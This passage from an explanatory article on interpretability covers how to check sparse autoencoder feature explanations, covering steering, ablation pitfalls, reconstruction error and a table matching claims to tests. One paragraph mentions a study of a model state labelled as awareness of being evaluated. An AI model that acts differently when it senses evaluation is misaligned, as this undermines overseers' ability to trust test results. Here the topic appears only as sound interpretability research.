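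Their steering experiment adds little evidence. Strongly amplifying three of the features, one at a time, either lowered the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems or left it unchanged. On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the two interventions that fell below that level probably damaged the model more generally.

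### How an intervention can mislead

A convincing causal test predicts a specific change in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce that answer.

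Simply removing a feature is much weaker evidence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. Many of these features help reconstruct one very large component of the model's internal state, and their other effects cancel out. Removing one feature upsets that balance, so the damage can be large whether or not its explanation is correct.

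Even a specific effect can be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an edit changed the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Conversely, if two pathways do the same job, removing a feature from one may have no effect even though the model uses it.

They also recommend keeping the SAE's reconstruction error when editing a feature. If $z$ is the original list of feature activations and $z'$ the edited one, the new internal state should be

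$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z).$$

Putting the SAE's reconstruction in place of $x$ would also remove everything the SAE failed to capture, and that could change the output too.

A causal effect also does not show which words best describe a feature. Anthropic tested an internal state that one of its tools had described as the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, and the state responded to interventions as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would have responded in the same way. Deciding between the two descriptions would require a test for which they predict different results.

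### Matching the check to the claim

For the "stop" feature, a researcher might make any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Suitable check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation predicts the feature's activations | A single score on fresh texts, compared with explanation-free rules and shuffled explanations | A rule or a shuffled explanation scores just as well |
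| A negated verb before "stop" triggers the feature | Pairs of texts that differ only in the negation, close negatives and paraphrases | The feature is equally active on "do stop" and "don't stop" |
| The model uses the feature to represent the negation | Swapping in the feature's activation from another text, with equally large changes to other features for comparison | The model's continuation doesn't change as predicted, or the other changes have the same effect |

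Evidence for one claim may not support another. The explanation "commands to stop" might predict activations well on texts where most negated uses of "stop" are commands, but fail on "I can't stop laughing". An explanation that correctly identifies what triggers an activation could still be wrong about what the model does with it.

A correct description of a feature's effect on the output may also do badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues developed an intervention score to test such descriptions, and found that they could use it to explain features that other methods missed.
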